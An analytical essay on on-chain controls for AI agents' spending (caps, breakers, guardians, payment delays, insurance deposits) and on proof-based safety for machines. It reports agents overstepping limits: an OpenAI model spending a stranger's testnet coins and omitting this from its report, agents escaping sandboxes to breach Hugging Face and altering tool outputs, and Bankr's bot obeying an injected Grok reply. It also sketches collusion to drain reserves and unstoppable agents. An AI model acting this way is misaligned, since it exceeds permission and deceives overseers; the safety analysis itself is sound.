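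A lower threshold would catch more of this but cause more false alarms. If the agent's honest daily spending follows a bell curve with a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $15,000, it will exceed $80,000 on about eight days a year. A threshold of $95,000 reduces that to about one day every two years, but lets a thief take another $15,000 a day. Real spending probably has more unusually large days than a bell curve does, so the owner would probably be interrupted more often than this.

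Detection software can look at more than the amount. *DeFiScreener* (2026) describes a tool that screens contracts for attacks by comparing them with past cases. In its test, the tool caught 98.55% of the attacks, and about one in six of its alarms was false. That share depends on how common attacks are, and they are rare in daily use. If the vault makes 50 payments a day and a detector wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000, the owner gets a false alarm every 20 days. If a real attack happens once every five years, the owner gets about 90 false alarms for each true one, and may have stopped checking before the real attack happens.

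Someone can also trip a breaker on purpose. Zellic's security audit finding *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces* warns that anyone with enough capital can do this by moving large sums through a shared platform. Other users' money then stays locked until an administrator intervenes. Zellic also notes that a threshold counted in tokens doesn't adjust to the token's price. If the price halves, users need to move twice as many tokens to make the same payments, so ordinary business may trip the breaker.

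A breaker can restrict a contract without stopping it. US stock exchanges suspend trading when the market falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day, but *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) argues for an intermediate state, in which a contract tightens its withdrawal and slippage limits and keeps running. In a replay of 547 days of past data, its design reduced the worst-case insolvency by 73%. The vault's breaker could lower the daily cap to $10,000. Urgent bills would still go through, and a thief who had tripped the breaker could take at most $310,000 over the next thirty days. The owner would still have to stop the agent eventually.

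### A guardian with a pause button

A guardian is a person or group whose key can pause a contract but can't move its money. Guardians can use information the contract lacks, such as a phone call from a supplier who hasn't received a payment. A guardian who panics, or a thief who steals the key, can interrupt the contract but can't use the key to take money.

Guardians have often been slow. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on blockchain finance, found that 87 of 183 victims had a pause function. Of these, 51 used it within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour. Elem and Talmon's 30-minute median is much faster, but they timed it from the alert and picked well-documented cases in which someone did intervene. They also count 601 attacks that an emergency measure might have limited, and someone used one in only 130 of them.

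The pause also has to cover the route the money takes. Balancer's developers had built some pools so that the power to pause them expired after a fixed period. Elem and Talmon report that nobody could pause the older pools when the November 2025 theft began. The team paused some newer ones after a monitoring firm, Hypernative, detected the attack. On Sonic, another network affected by the theft, the operators froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours. The attacker still took 78.5% of the funds by signing permits, like the one for the coffee subscription, that let a different address move the tokens.

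A pause can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a borrower owes $7,500 against 5 ether worth $10,000, on a platform where the debt may not exceed 80% of the collateral. A guardian pauses the platform, and ether falls from $2,000 to $1,800. The debt is now 83% of the collateral. The borrower has $500 ready, and repaying it would bring the debt down to 78%, but the pause blocks repayments. When the platform reopens, a liquidator may act before the borrower can repay, and take part of the collateral at a discount.

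A narrower pause avoids this. Elem and Talmon give the example of suspending liquidations while people can still deposit and repay. This protects borrowers but exposes lenders to losses, because some loans will exceed their collateral if prices keep falling. After a theft, the betting platform Polymarket let users do nothing but cancel bets for about an hour, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again*. Narrow measures don't seem to take longer than broad ones. In Elem and Talmon's 52 cases, measures aimed at one account or function took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for those that stopped a whole platform or network.

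The vault's owner faces the same problem if the agent manages a loan elsewhere, because pausing every payment also stops the agent from adding collateral. The owner should keep a separate way to add it.

### Delays on large payments

A delay gives the owner time to object before the money leaves. Earlier examples delayed changes to the rules, but a contract can also delay payments. The contract records the request, waits, and pays unless someone with the right key has cancelled it.

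The amount triggers the delay, so an agent could avoid it by splitting a large payment into small ones. To prevent this, the contract has to base the delay on the day's total. Suppose the vault pays the first $20,000 of each calendar day at once and holds anything further for 24 hours. If the owner reviews the waiting payments at least once every 24 hours and cancels the wrong ones, a fault can cost at most $40,000, the immediate allowance for two calendar days. Without the delay, the same fault could cost $200,000.

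If the owner doesn't look for 72 hours, the delay lowers the maximum loss only from $400,000 to $320,000, because the held payments from the first three calendar days have gone out by then.

Every honest payment above the daily $20,000 also has to wait, so in a sense false alarms are constant, though each one causes only a delay. Delays suit an agent that pays bills better than one that trades. A supplier can usually wait a day for its money, but a day is often too long for a trade because the price will have changed, and a payment to rescue a loan may arrive too late.

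### When the guardian is also a model

Few owners can watch an agent around the clock, so they may ask a second AI model to act as its guardian. If the guardian is a copy of the agent's model, it may make the same mistakes. If both read the same forged notice about a supplier's new address, the guardian may approve every payment that the agent was tricked into making. An attacker who knows about the guardian can also write a message meant to fool both.

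Using different models helps only if they detect different things. In a small test reported in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) asked three models from different companies to find broken rules in records of AI agents at work, and took the majority verdict. In a sample of 30 office tasks, two human reviewers agreed on five violations, and the majority verdict caught one of them. On 30 customer-service tasks, it matched the reviewers 27 times. Five violations are too few to estimate a rate, and the models were judging finished records, not live payments.

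The guardian also needs evidence that the agent can't alter. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation found that agents had changed what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A guardian that reads the ledger directly can check what the agent paid without relying on the agent's account.

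The safest arrangement lets a model guardian pause the vault but not restart it. If the guardian pauses it needlessly, the owner loses some time. If the guardian has the same fault as the agent and does nothing, the caps still hold, but the loss continues until a person notices. Owners should therefore base their worst-case estimate on how long a person would take to respond, even if the model usually responds within seconds.

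### The Bankr theft

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by giving an AI agent instructions in ordinary language. On 19 May 2026 it announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. According to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*, the company halted transactions after receiving reports of compromised wallets, before it had identified the 14.

The company therefore intervened itself, after the theft had begun. Bitcoinist (2026) reports that Bankr shut down swaps, transfers and token launches, which interrupted every customer's trading. The shutdown wouldn't have stopped an attacker who had the wallets' private keys, because a key also works outside Bankr's service. Bankr seems to have thought the attacker might have the keys, since it told victims to abandon the wallets and move any remaining funds to new ones.

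Reports differ on how much was lost. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* puts the total at about $150,000 for all 14 wallets, and The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts it at $170,000 or more. According to Bitcoinist, some users reported losing up to $150,000 from a single wallet and nobody had confirmed the total. Three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000, though some of that may have come from elsewhere.

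The cause is also uncertain. Yu Xian, a co-founder of the security firm SlowMist, said the attacker had exploited the trust between Bankr's bot and Grok, the chatbot on X, to get unauthorized transactions approved. But his post, which The Merkle reproduces, cites a reply from Bankr's own bot. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur whose wallet the attacker drained, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his account. That would fit a stolen private key. Bankr also told users to check their devices for malware.

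An earlier theft makes the Grok explanation less convincing. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* describes how an attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded in a public reply. Bankr's bot treated the reply as a command and sent away 3 billion DRB tokens, worth about $200,000. About 80% of them were later returned. Bankr had blocked commands from Grok's replies but left the block out of its latest version. It restored the block after this theft, so the same trick shouldn't have worked later that month. The Merkle includes the Morse code in its account of the 14 wallets, and may have confused the two incidents.

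Bankr promised to reimburse all the losses. Its customers had to rely on the company being willing and able to pay.

### Money set aside for victims

A company can make such a promise more credible by depositing money before anything goes wrong. Hua and colleagues propose a system in which an agent's provider, the company that runs it, locks a deposit in a smart contract. They note that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, so a customer's loss can be far larger than the compensation.

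A promise in their system is a rule that a program can check. In their example, an email assistant may write only to addresses on a list. The provider also sets a fixed payout, say 0.1 ether, and deposits a reserve, say 1 ether. The contract stores the payout and a fingerprint of the rule, so the provider can't quietly change either. In symbols, the check is

φ(T; θ) = satisfied or violated,

where T is the record of what the agent did, θ holds the settings, such as the list of addresses, and φ is the program that compares them. If T contains an email to an address outside the list, the result is "violated". A promise like "never send money to people I don't like" doesn't qualify, because no program can check it.

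A claim then goes through four steps:

1. The user notices the violation and files a claim with a small bond, which discourages baseless claims.
2. The contract sets aside 0.1 ether from the reserve.
3. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, which checks it against fingerprints the agent's software published during the session.
4. If the record shows a violation, or the provider sends nothing or an altered record, the contract pays the user 0.1 ether and returns the bond. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

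Users can also keep signed receipts of each action. In tests on Base, the researchers deleted a forbidden action from the record before its fingerprint reached the blockchain. A claim then succeeded only with a receipt. The system doesn't cover a provider that tampers with the recording software.

### How many violations the records show

Hua and colleagues tested the checks on three benchmarks. AgentDojo plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, τ³-bench has agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, and ClawsBench gives them office tasks. The facts a check needs are often in ordinary conversation, where a program can't reliably find them, so the researchers changed the software for two of the benchmarks to also produce structured records, such as a customer's approval of one exact action.

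| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detection with original records | Detection with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93.4% | Not tested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall rate of 79.8% uses AgentDojo's original figure, so the whole improvement comes from τ³-bench. AgentDojo's high score is also partly due to how the researchers wrote the promises. At least one promise forbids the specific phishing link that the attacker uses, which a real provider wouldn't know in advance. The violation counts for the other two benchmarks come from the same panel of three models that missed four of the five violations in the office sample.

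The checks also flagged 6.7% of the runs without a violation, or 7.4% with structured records. In most of these cases, the user had authorized a recipient in conversation, which the program couldn't detect. If 1% of 10,000 sessions contain a violation, these rates give about 80 justified findings and 730 mistaken ones. About 90% of the claims against a provider would be undeserved if every user with a finding filed one.

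### What a deposit can't cover or deter

A reserve of 1 ether covers ten claims of 0.1 ether, and further claims wait until someone adds money. If one fault affects a thousand users at once, ten get paid and 990 wait. The provider chooses the size of the reserve, and the system does not require it to match expected losses. Even a successful claim may cover little of the loss. If Lobstar Wilde's operator had held such a promise, he would have received 0.1 ether, about $200 at $2,000 per ether, for the loss of tokens worth up to $450,000.

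Hua and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider can also drain the reserve. If it knows how to make the agent break a promise, it can do so in its own sessions and collect the payouts. Users can see the reserve on the ledger before they start a session, but the money may be gone by the time they file a claim.

A deposit gives an honest provider a reason to prevent violations. If it expects five violations a month and loses 0.1 ether for each, it should be willing to spend up to 0.5 ether a month to prevent them. The incentive weakens when the deposit runs out, because further violations then harm only the provider's reputation until it adds more money.

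None of this deters a model indifferent to money, because the contract pays claims from the provider's deposit. A malicious model could use the system to pay an accomplice. The accomplice opens a session as an ordinary user, the model breaks a promise there, and the contract sends the accomplice 0.1 ether. The contract pays only once per promise in each session, but the accomplice can keep opening new sessions until the reserve is empty.

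## Harm that never passes through the contract

The Coverage premise is that every harmful act must pass through the contract. A contract can refuse only the requests that reach it, so caps, allowlists and waiting periods have no effect on what an agent does elsewhere. An owner who only wants to protect the money in a wallet can meet this premise fairly easily. Someone worried about an AI catastrophe will find it much harder to meet, because few of the catastrophes people fear are thefts from a wallet.

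### Four kinds of harm

The research firm's wallet contract has very different powers over the different kinds of harm its agent could do.

| Kind of harm | Example | What the contract can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the assets it holds | The agent sends the firm's USDC to a thief | Payments above the cap or to an unlisted address |
| Harm to others through permitted payments | The agent buys something dangerous for 100 USDC | The payment, but only if the amount or payee breaks a rule |
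| Harm through accounts it doesn't govern | The agent spends from a stranger's account | Nothing |
| Harm by words, code or machines | The agent breaks into another company's servers | Nothing |

Most of the losses calculated for the $1,000,000 vault belong in the first row. The price crash that a thousand agents could cause by selling together belongs in the second, since every sale follows the rules and people without agents lose money. A single plan can fall into several rows, as when an agent buys a password and then uses it to break into a server.

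### What $100 can buy

Suppose the firm's agent is malicious and spends 100 USDC on a stolen password for a shipping company's network. It uses the password to shut down the company's booking system for three days, which costs the company $5 million. The contract has worked as the owner intended, and the firm has lost 100 USDC, half its wallet's daily limit.

The cap limits spending, but the damage also depends on how much harm each dollar can do. If an agent spends at most C dollars and each dollar does at most m dollars' worth of harm, the total is at most

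m × C.

When a thief takes the firm's own money, m is 1, so a cap on spending is also a cap on the loss. In the shipping example, m is 50,000. To keep the harm below $1 million, the firm would need a cap of less than $20, and it would have to know that nothing on sale does more than $50,000 of damage per dollar. The firm can't get that maximum from the contract, and it can infer little about it from the price of a password, because sellers don't charge for the damage their buyers might do.

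An allowlist helps more than a lower cap here. If the agent may pay only five data suppliers, it can't pay the person selling the password. But this works only if the suppliers sell a narrow range of things. A company that rents out computers, for example, is useful to honest agents because its machines can run almost anything, but that also means an agent could use them to attack somebody else.

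A spending cap does limit harm that takes a lot of money. If a plan requires $1 million of rented computing, an agent that can spend 200 USDC a day would need 5,000 days, or more than 13 years, to pay for it. But a thousand agents with the same cap could pay for it in five days if they pooled their money.

The payment itself didn't hurt the shipping company. The agent still had to use the password, and the company could have required a second login code. But that protection would come from the shipping company's security, not from the firm's wallet. The agent might also get a password without paying for it.

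### Coins from a stranger's account

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's research models paid for its work from an account nobody had given it. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the model was in internal training and had been told to update a crypto trading prototype and deploy contracts on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose coins have no market value. Deploying a contract there still costs a fee in those coins.

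The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's account, that OpenAI had not given the model a wallet with coins and that the model wasn't allowed to spend from any wallet it found. The model first tried to get coins from faucets, services that give them to developers, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. When that failed, it derived accounts from public recovery phrases that developers commonly use. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which a wallet generates its private keys. The model checked 362 addresses and spent from one that held enough.

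The model's reasoning log, quoted by Protos in *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, includes the question of whether this was ethical. The model decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and the coins worthless. Its final report left out where the coins had come from. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September.

The financial harm was close to zero, and the model may have been right that nobody would miss the coins. But it substituted its own estimate of the harm for permission it didn't have. OpenAI drew the same conclusion. A model that reasons this way about worthless coins might do so about valuable ones, although a single case with public keys is weak evidence of that. The omission from the final report is more worrying, since an owner who relies on such reports wouldn't have known to investigate.

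A limit on the model's own wallet would not have prevented this. If OpenAI had given it a smart contract wallet with a spending cap of zero, the cap would have held, but the model could still have signed for the stranger's account. The network would have checked only that the signature was valid. Only a contract holding the stranger's coins could have refused the payment. On-chain limits protect particular accounts, and an agent can reach many accounts without them.

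A strict cap could give an agent a reason to look for other money. This model started looking because it had no funds, and a small allowance of test coins might have prevented the episode. An owner whose contract blocks a payment can't assume that the agent will stop trying to make it.

OpenAI responded by adding safeguards against live internet access in such cases. According to Engadget, it also monitors all traffic and alerts its security staff if a model does get online. Blocking internet access guards against much more harm than a wallet can, because an agent that is offline can't reach anyone's account. But it suits only agents that can work offline, and the research firm's agent has to go online to buy data.

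### The Hugging Face breach

About two weeks later, other OpenAI agents did far more damage without paying for anything. They broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, during tests of how well they could exploit software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened.

In May, models in training found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that installs software packages. The service had internet access for downloading those packages, and the models got it to send other requests too. In early July, OpenAI closed one route and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages. By 8 July, the models had a new message board and were back on the internet.

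They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Stuck agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed publicly, and combined them with previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of servers. They also obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data.

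Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the intrusion to their own agents the next day. OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot" and says no human directed the agents' dangerous actions.

The agents don't seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face, so they are poor examples of a malicious model, but that did not make its servers any safer. Most of the agents already had the answers but believed that the test also checked how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

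The outside evidence covers only part of what happened. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says it also worked with CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its findings. The account of May and June still depends largely on OpenAI.

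No payment limit would have affected the breach, because OpenAI was already supplying the computers and the credentials were free. The breach could have gone ahead in the same way even if each agent's wallet had a perfectly enforced cap of one cent a day.

OpenAI tried to restrict these actions by running the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can do outside them. But the sandboxes allowed requests to the package service, and the agents used that service to reach everything else. A wallet has a similar gap if it allows any call to the USDC contract without checking which function the agent uses. Anderson wanted a reference monitor to check every attempt to reach data. This is manageable for a wallet that only makes payments, but harder for an agent that writes and runs software, because it has far more ways to act.

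Harm done through words can be even harder to intercept. If the firm's agent emails a customer false instructions for using a dangerous machine, the message goes through the same channel as accurate advice. A program can check the recipient's address, but detecting the false instructions would require knowledge of how the machine works.

### Contracts that the agent writes

The contracts discussed so far belong to the agent's owner. Marino and Juels (2025, since revised) consider agents that deploy their own, and argue that giving agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates new kinds of AI harm. In their running example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme, a contract that pays early investors with later investors' money.

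They call the first new source of harm autonomy, meaning that outsiders have trouble stopping the agent. No bank can block the scheme's payments, and usually nobody can delete its code. The contract can keep taking money from new victims after the owner shuts down the agent that wrote it.

Anyone can open a blockchain account without giving a name, so investigators may not be able to trace a harmful scheme to a particular agent, or even tell whether an AI or a person is behind it. If they can't, they won't know which agent to shut down or how many others are running similar schemes. An agent that raises money for a harmful plan through ordinary trading could escape notice altogether, because its trades look like everyone else's.

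A smart contract pays automatically once its conditions are met, so strangers can work for an agent without trusting it. Marino and Juels extend their example to an agent that bets on the deaths of politicians and then offers a reward for killing them. The reward could outlast the agent, and the people who try to claim it may never learn that an AI offered it.

All three depend on features that also make the firm's cap reliable. For example, a contract's code runs as written whatever anyone argues, which keeps the cap in place but also leaves the pyramid scheme's victims unable to get an exception from its code.

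The Information premise also limits criminals who rely on automatic payment. A contract can't observe a crime, so it needs an oracle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle can guarantee that a report came from a certain website, but not that the report is true. News reports might be enough to confirm a politician's death. For most other jobs, somebody has to judge whether the work was done, and the person doing it would have to trust that judge. Automatic payment works best for goods that a program can check, such as a file that matches a known fingerprint.

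Marino and Juels acknowledge other limits to their argument. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money often identify their customers. The public ledger can help investigators as well as hide criminals, and the issuers of dollar tokens can freeze funds. Critics might also say that these are familiar blockchain crimes, now committed by AI agents. Marino and Juels reply that agents add scale, a tendency to err or be misaligned, and intermediate goals such as gathering resources. This is a good reason to expect more such crimes, though not necessarily new kinds of crime.

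The firm could prevent its agent from launching such a contract from the firm's wallet by limiting the wallet to USDC transfers to listed suppliers. But the agent can create a new account without permission, and it then needs only enough coins for the network's fees. An accomplice could send them, or the agent could find them in somebody else's account, as OpenAI's model did.

### How unstoppable an agent can be

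Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers in their survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group drawn from several universities. The survey was published in June 2026 and revised in August. Such agents could arise when AI agents hold cryptocurrency and run on decentralized systems, which are spread over many computers that no single party controls. Allen and colleagues also say that researchers still have to find out which of the threats they list are realistic. Juels is one of the survey's two editors, so it isn't independent support for his paper with Marino.

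"Unstoppable" describes a contract better than a model. Every computer on the network has a copy of the contract, so the contract keeps running if one is switched off. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other blockchains have had several. A large language model needs far more computing power than a contract can use, so it has to run on somebody's machines. If the firm's agent copies itself to rented computers, the hosting company can turn the copy off.

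Money makes this less certain, because a copy with funds in a contract could rent machines from several companies and replace any that shut it down. It would need only one willing seller at a time. Marino and Juels also describe a partnership between ElizaOS, which makes software for building agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network. The partnership lets developers run agents on a decentralized network of protected hardware, where there is no single hosting company to ask to shut them down.

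The survey is more sceptical about agents' independence than its warning suggests. Coin Insider reports in *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone* that the researchers disputed claims that blockchains can make agents fully autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay its bills, but the agent still depends on the people who run its computers and accept its money.

Allen and colleagues also give a reason to build on-chain limits: they expect defences inside AI models to be inadequate as agents gain more autonomy and access to infrastructure, and they think crypto tools can provide assurances that those defences can't. Smart contracts can therefore restrict one agent and help another escape restriction, depending on who writes them.

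### A limited wallet, an unlimited one, or none

A supporter of on-chain limits could answer that a restricted account is still safer than an unrestricted one. Marino and Juels would presumably agree, since they recommend research into spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature, and kill switches for contracts. The answer is right if the same agent has the same job either way, because a cap removes some of the harmful things the agent could do and adds none, though it may give the agent an incentive to look for money elsewhere.

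Spending limits may also affect how many owners give their agents money. Suppose ten firms would give an agent an uncapped wallet holding 10,000 USDC, and a hundred would if the wallet were capped at 200 USDC a day. If every agent goes wrong and each owner takes 72 hours to stop it, the ten uncapped agents can lose a total of 100,000 USDC. The hundred capped agents can each spend four days' allowance, for a total of 80,000 USDC.

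The owners as a group have less to lose in the second case, even though there are ten times as many agents. The risk to everyone else may be higher, because a hundred agents can now buy the stolen password instead of ten. The cap protects the owners who choose it, but not the shipping company, which has no say in it. An allowlist of harmless suppliers would protect both if owners used one.

Owners could give agents no money. This removes the easiest way to buy something harmful, and it makes a violation easier to recognise because an agent that pays anyway has clearly broken a rule. But it doesn't bound the harm either. Marino and Juels point out that agents may learn to use cryptocurrency without being given access, and OpenAI's model had no wallet when it started its task.

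Emergency stops have a similar limitation. A guardian can stop payments by pausing the wallet, but the agent can still do anything that doesn't need the wallet. To stop the agent, the owner has to shut down its software and revoke its logins to other services.

### Machines that act only on proof

If a contract can't cover enough of an agent's actions, one response is to put similar checks on machines. The central idea of *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is a "provable contract", secure hardware that controls a device and checks an action against a formal specification before the device carries it out. The paper describes this as a generalization of smart contracts to drones, robots, chemical synthesis and the chips that run AI. Such a device would not carry out an action without proof of compliance, much as the firm's wallet blocks a payment above the cap.

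The proof can come from an untrusted AI, as with the Airlock designed by Ciliberto and colleagues. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker of only 300 lines that can verify proofs covering all of mainstream mathematics.

They also propose "provable meta-contracts", which restrict how anyone may create or change the other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote. This addresses the Control premise. They want to avoid giving small groups too much power over dangerous equipment, because an advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the members.

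Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and releases it from drones. In their plan, each stage has its own check. The design software won't produce a virus without proof that it is safe for people, the chips won't run uncertified AI, and the DNA machine and the drones won't operate without a proof. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them.

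This would bring many harms done by code and machines under some kind of contract. But an ordinary DNA machine will still make whatever its user orders, so the plan needs a global standard, and existing equipment would have to be replaced. Limits in a smart contract are much easier to introduce, because the only way to move the money it holds is to call its code.

Even software that meets its specification may not stop an intruder. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had valid credentials that users had exposed. This specification would have let them log in, though proven software might have stopped them later, when they exploited flaws in the code.

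### Whether proof is the only way

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem. It concerns a set of axioms T and a statement φ, and says that if φ is true in every model of T, meaning every possible world that fits the axioms, then φ has a proof from T:

if T ⊨ φ, then T ⊢ φ.

If a safety property has no proof, it is false in at least one logical model. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that there must be a way to violate the property and that a powerful enough AI may well find it.

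This is correct for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can check them one at a time. An engineer who fails to find a proof still doesn't know whether the device is safe.

For a laboratory, the axioms describe only part of the world, so the model in which the safety property fails may be a world that fits the axioms but differs from ours. The AI would then have nothing to exploit. A false axiom is more dangerous, because the laboratory can then be unsafe even if the proof has no errors.

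### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson's 2024 objections to this programme concern the step from mathematics to the physical world. A proof about a wallet covers the money itself, because the money is the balances on a ledger, but a proof about a DNA machine covers only a description of the machine, its materials and the people its products might reach.

The difficulty depends on the rule. A program can check "Never make a sequence on this list" without any knowledge of biology, as easily as a wallet checks a list of payees. But the list won't include a dangerous sequence that nobody has discovered. Checking "Never make anything unsafe for humans", which is closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro ask of the design software, would require a model of how any sequence could affect any person. If the machine refused to make anything that hadn't been proven safe, it would probably block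 most useful research as well.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had earlier raised a similar doubt. He argued that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. For a DNA machine, the model is much more likely to be wrong because of gaps in what biologists know about disease than because of new physics.

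The hardware also needs accurate information about its surroundings. Suppose a freezer holding dangerous samples opens only when the laboratory door is shut. A sensor on the door acts as the oracle. If someone holds a magnet against the sensor so that it always reports a closed door, the hardware can apply its rule correctly and still open the freezer while the door is open. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems.

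An attacker may also have physical access to the machine. On a blockchain, if one person alters the program on their own computer, the other computers reject its results, but no other computers check a DNA machine in a locked room. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest networks of devices that watch for intrusion, and chips that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. They admit that an attacker could trigger these defences just to disable the machine, and that anyone with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. They would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack, which is itself a claim about the physical world.

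The paper gives a partial answer. It calls for methods that bound the errors in a physical model, and for proofs that a bad outcome has less than a stated probability. It also includes a separate check at each stage of an attack, so no single model has to be perfect. If an attack must get past five checks, and each independently lets through 1% of attempts, only one attempt in 10 billion succeeds.

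But the 1% is an estimate from a model, and the five checks may not be independent. If they all use the same type of secure chip, one flaw in that chip could defeat all of them. The result might still be far safer than today's laboratories, but the harm would no longer be impossible, and impossibility was the advantage Tegmark and Omohundro claimed for proof over other kinds of evidence.

The mathematics and software have advanced a long way since 2023. That year, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that efforts to verify Ethereum were progressing but incomplete, and that AI wasn't yet good enough to verify code by itself. By 2026, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's AI agents had written proofs for 35 real contracts.

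Secure hardware is also widely used. Allen and colleagues say that systems using trusted computing, which includes protected chips, now construct nearly half of Ethereum's blocks. Such a chip can certify which program it ran, but not that running the program was safe for anyone outside the computer. These chips are therefore not yet enough to build a DNA machine that works only when given proof of safety.

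The proposal looks most practical when the rule depends on few facts about the world. A DNA synthesizer could reject sequences on a list, and a drone could be built not to take off without a signed permit. Both machines would have to resist tampering, but neither would have to determine whether an act would harm people. Like an allowlist in a wallet, these controls would block particular acts but would not limit the harm from permitted ones.
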